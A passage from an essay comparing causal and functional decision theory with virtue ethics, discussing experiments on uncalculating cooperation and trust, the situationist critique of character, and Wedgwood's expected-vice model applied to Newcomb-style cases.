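CDT can explain all of this. Opening the envelope causes the second player to leave, so a follower of CDT has a causal reason to keep it sealed. With the envelope sealed, cheating would end a partnership worth more to her than the average temptation, so she also has a causal reason to cooperate. She doesn't need to suppose that anyone's forecast depends on her decision. In this model, uncalculating loyalty is valuable because the second player can see her calculating and leaves in response, so its value isn't evidence for FDT over CDT.

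Hoffman and colleagues apply the model to love. The economist Robert Frank had argued that people in love are visibly committed to staying with their partners. Critics replied that someone could be in love today and leave tomorrow, as Joe could if he proposed sincerely and later changed his mind. The envelope model requires only that people can't secretly consider the alternatives. Someone who suggests a prenuptial agreement, for example, reveals that they have been considering them. But the model depends on a continuing relationship, so it doesn't explain why Joe should stay once Kate can no longer influence him.

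In a variation, looking also shows the first player how likely another round is. People might then do best by never considering whether an interaction is their last, so some would cooperate even in one-shot interactions. This gives a causal explanation of why someone like Owen might buy flowers for Ruth without a second thought. But it explains only how the habit might have developed. If Owen does stop to think, and cares only about money, then under CDT he should still keep the $20.

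Hoffman and colleagues conclude that genuine altruism is possible, because altruists who think only of other people's benefit win enough trust to make up for the occasional disaster. The model supports the claim that such people could prosper, but it can't show what they are thinking, because a player who left the envelope sealed out of love would get the same payoffs as one who did so by calculation.

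### Do people trust those who don't check?

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments that tested the idea. In one, participants could find out exactly what cooperating would cost before they chose. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants considered the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Those who did so seemed more trustworthy to observers and were in fact more trustworthy.

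In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the first experiment with 1,306 pairs of participants. One member of each pair had 10 pence and could help someone who had apparently lost money to a cheat. Helping would cost her between nothing and 10 pence, and she could check the exact cost before deciding. The other member then decided how much of another 10 pence to send her. The researchers tripled that amount, and she chose what share to give back.

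Among people in her position, 78% checked when observers couldn't see whether they had, compared with 69% when observers could. Helpers who hadn't checked gave back 48.7% of what they received, compared with 43.5% for helpers who had, so not checking was evidence of trustworthiness.

The evidence that observers responded to whether helpers had checked was weaker. They sent 63.4% of their money to helpers who hadn't checked and 60.6% to those who had, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Among observers who had understood the instructions well, the difference was larger, at 68.3% against 62.7%, and significant.

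A rough calculation from these figures suggests that uncalculating people did not gain. On average, a helper who hadn't checked received 19.0 pence and kept 9.7, while a helper who had checked received 18.2 pence and kept 10.3. Those who hadn't checked received slightly more, but they gave back more than the difference. A selfish person would have done best by skipping the check to make a good impression and then giving nothing back. Trustworthy people might still gain over a longer relationship, as they do in the envelope game, but this experiment had only one round of trust.

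CDT can also easily explain the fall from 78% to 69%, since being seen to check could cause an observer to send less. Most people checked when nobody could see them, which suggests that many of those who didn't check in public were trying to make a good impression.

Observers seem to care whether good behaviour could have been strategic. In Gambetta and Przepiorka's *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (2014), participants divided money with another person and later played a trust game. Only some knew that the trust game was coming. Players trusted a generous giver more when she hadn't known about the trust game and they could be sure of what she had given, and less when her generosity might have been strategic or her report of it might have been a lie.

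A selfish follower of FDT could therefore be at a disadvantage even if she always kept her promises. People who recognised that her honesty depended on their ability to predict her might reasonably wonder whether she would stay honest if that ability declined. Someone who values honesty for its own sake doesn't raise this worry, and she will behave honestly under CDT too.

### Does character predict behaviour?

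All of this assumes that people have characters stable enough for others to read. Psychologists and philosophers known as situationists doubt this, arguing that trivial features of a situation often explain behaviour better than character does. Alfano mentions moods, smells, background noise and the presence of bystanders, which can all affect whether people help.

According to Alfano, measures of a person's traits rarely correlate with their behavior at more than about 0.3, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, by contrast, about two-thirds of participants followed instructions to the end, giving someone what they believed were dangerous electric shocks.

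This problem is worst for honesty and fidelity, the virtues most like promise-keeping. Alfano calls them "high-fidelity" virtues because they require near-perfect consistency. Someone who gives to charity a fifth of the times she could may count as charitable, but someone who refrains from stealing on 70% of occasions isn't honest.

Some defenders of virtue ethics reply that virtue was always a rare ideal, so we should expect most people to lack it. Alfano objects that virtue then can't explain most of what people do. Others divide character into narrower traits, such as courage under rifle fire or honesty in a good mood. But virtue ethics identifies virtues by their reasons, and being in a good mood isn't a reason to be honest. Hurka (2020) notes in *Virtues and vices* that still others question the psychological evidence itself.

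FDT can accommodate narrow traits more easily, because a policy may prescribe different actions in different situations, but the argument from everyday prediction can't accommodate them. If a man is brave only when he is cheerful, like Alfano's Romo, friends who have always met him on good days will wrongly expect him to help them on a bad one. Their prediction reflects his mood when they met him and is little evidence of how he will decide when they need his help.

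A correlation of 0.3 is still enough to make some promises worth keeping. Suppose half of all people keep their promises, and an observer's judgements correlate with their behaviour at 0.3. If the observer trusts half the people she meets, she will trust 65% of those who keep their promises and 35% of those who don't. By the condition given earlier, people who keep their promises then do better on average if what they give up by doing so is less than 46% of the benefit of being trusted. Participants' predictions in the 1993 experiment had a similar correlation with the actual choices, about 0.33. Situationism is therefore compatible with bargains like the hitchhiker's. But a selfish follower of FDT should count only the part of this correlation that depends on her own decision, and much of the rest could come from a cheerful manner or a quiet room.

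Alfano ends by proposing that people use situational influences to imitate virtue. A man who knows he is patient only after breakfast could schedule difficult conversations for mid-morning. CDT can recommend this as a kind of precommitment.

### Combining virtue with expected value

Situationist critics accept that their arguments don't apply to theories about virtuous acts, as opposed to virtuous people. Wedgwood's theory is about acts. He evaluates an act by how just, kind or prudent it is, and applies the mathematics of expected value to those qualities.

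Each act has a degree of each virtue, which may depend on facts the person is unsure of. Wedgwood measures how far the act falls short of the best available act in each respect, and calls the shortfall a degree of vice. The overall expected vice of an act is:

**Sum over vices and possible worlds of (weight of the vice) × (degree of the vice in that world) × P(world | act)**

A person has most reason to choose the act with the lowest total. Wedgwood illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Seth Lazar. Alice can survive a lethal attack only by killing Bill and using his body as a shield, and she is 90% sure that Bill ordered the attack. Killing him is unjust to degree 10 if he didn't order it, and not unjust at all if he did. Letting herself die is imprudent to degree 10, because Wedgwood counts reasonable concern for oneself as a virtue.

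| Alice's choice | Expected injustice | Expected imprudence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Bill | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Let herself die | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Alice therefore has most reason to defend herself. A rule of minimising the expected wrongness of her act would require her to die, because dying would certainly wrong no one. Wedgwood also allows reasonable people to weigh the virtues differently. If Alice were a saint who gave more weight to justice and less to her own safety, the totals might be 9 for killing Bill and 8 for dying, and she would have most reason to give up her life.

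Wedgwood keeps decision theory's weighting by probability and its assumption that degrees of value can be measured and added. He also keeps the idea from virtue ethics that there are several virtues, which can conflict, and that they belong to acts and not just to results. So a killing can be worse than a failure to prevent a death even if the outcomes are equally bad. But Wedgwood is inclined to leave out character and motive, so his preferred version doesn't assess what Ines was thinking on the drive, and it allows a person to do the most virtuous thing by luck.

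Wedgwood also doesn't say where the weights come from. He says only that prudence and justice should each have some weight, and that no virtue should have infinitely more weight than the others. Because someone could choose weights to fit almost any verdict, the weights, like preferences, explain a person's conduct only if they stay the same from one case to the next.

Wedgwood doesn't discuss Newcomb's problem, but on the most natural reading of the formula, prudence favours taking both boxes, as CDT does. Although the formula uses the same conditional probability as EDT, it measures imprudence as a shortfall from the best act available in each possible world. Taking one box falls short by $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty, while taking both boxes never falls short.

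The rescued hitchhiker's choice is different because it involves more than prudence. Paying is less prudent than refusing by $1,000, but refusing would be unfaithful and ungrateful, and Wedgwood suggests that fidelity and gratitude might belong on the list of virtues. If they outweigh the fare, she should pay, regardless of how accurately the driver predicted her choice. Owen should buy Ruth's flowers for the same reason. The woman who wakes from the long sleep should keep her leg, and the person who can see the bomb should take the other box, because neither owes the predictor anything.
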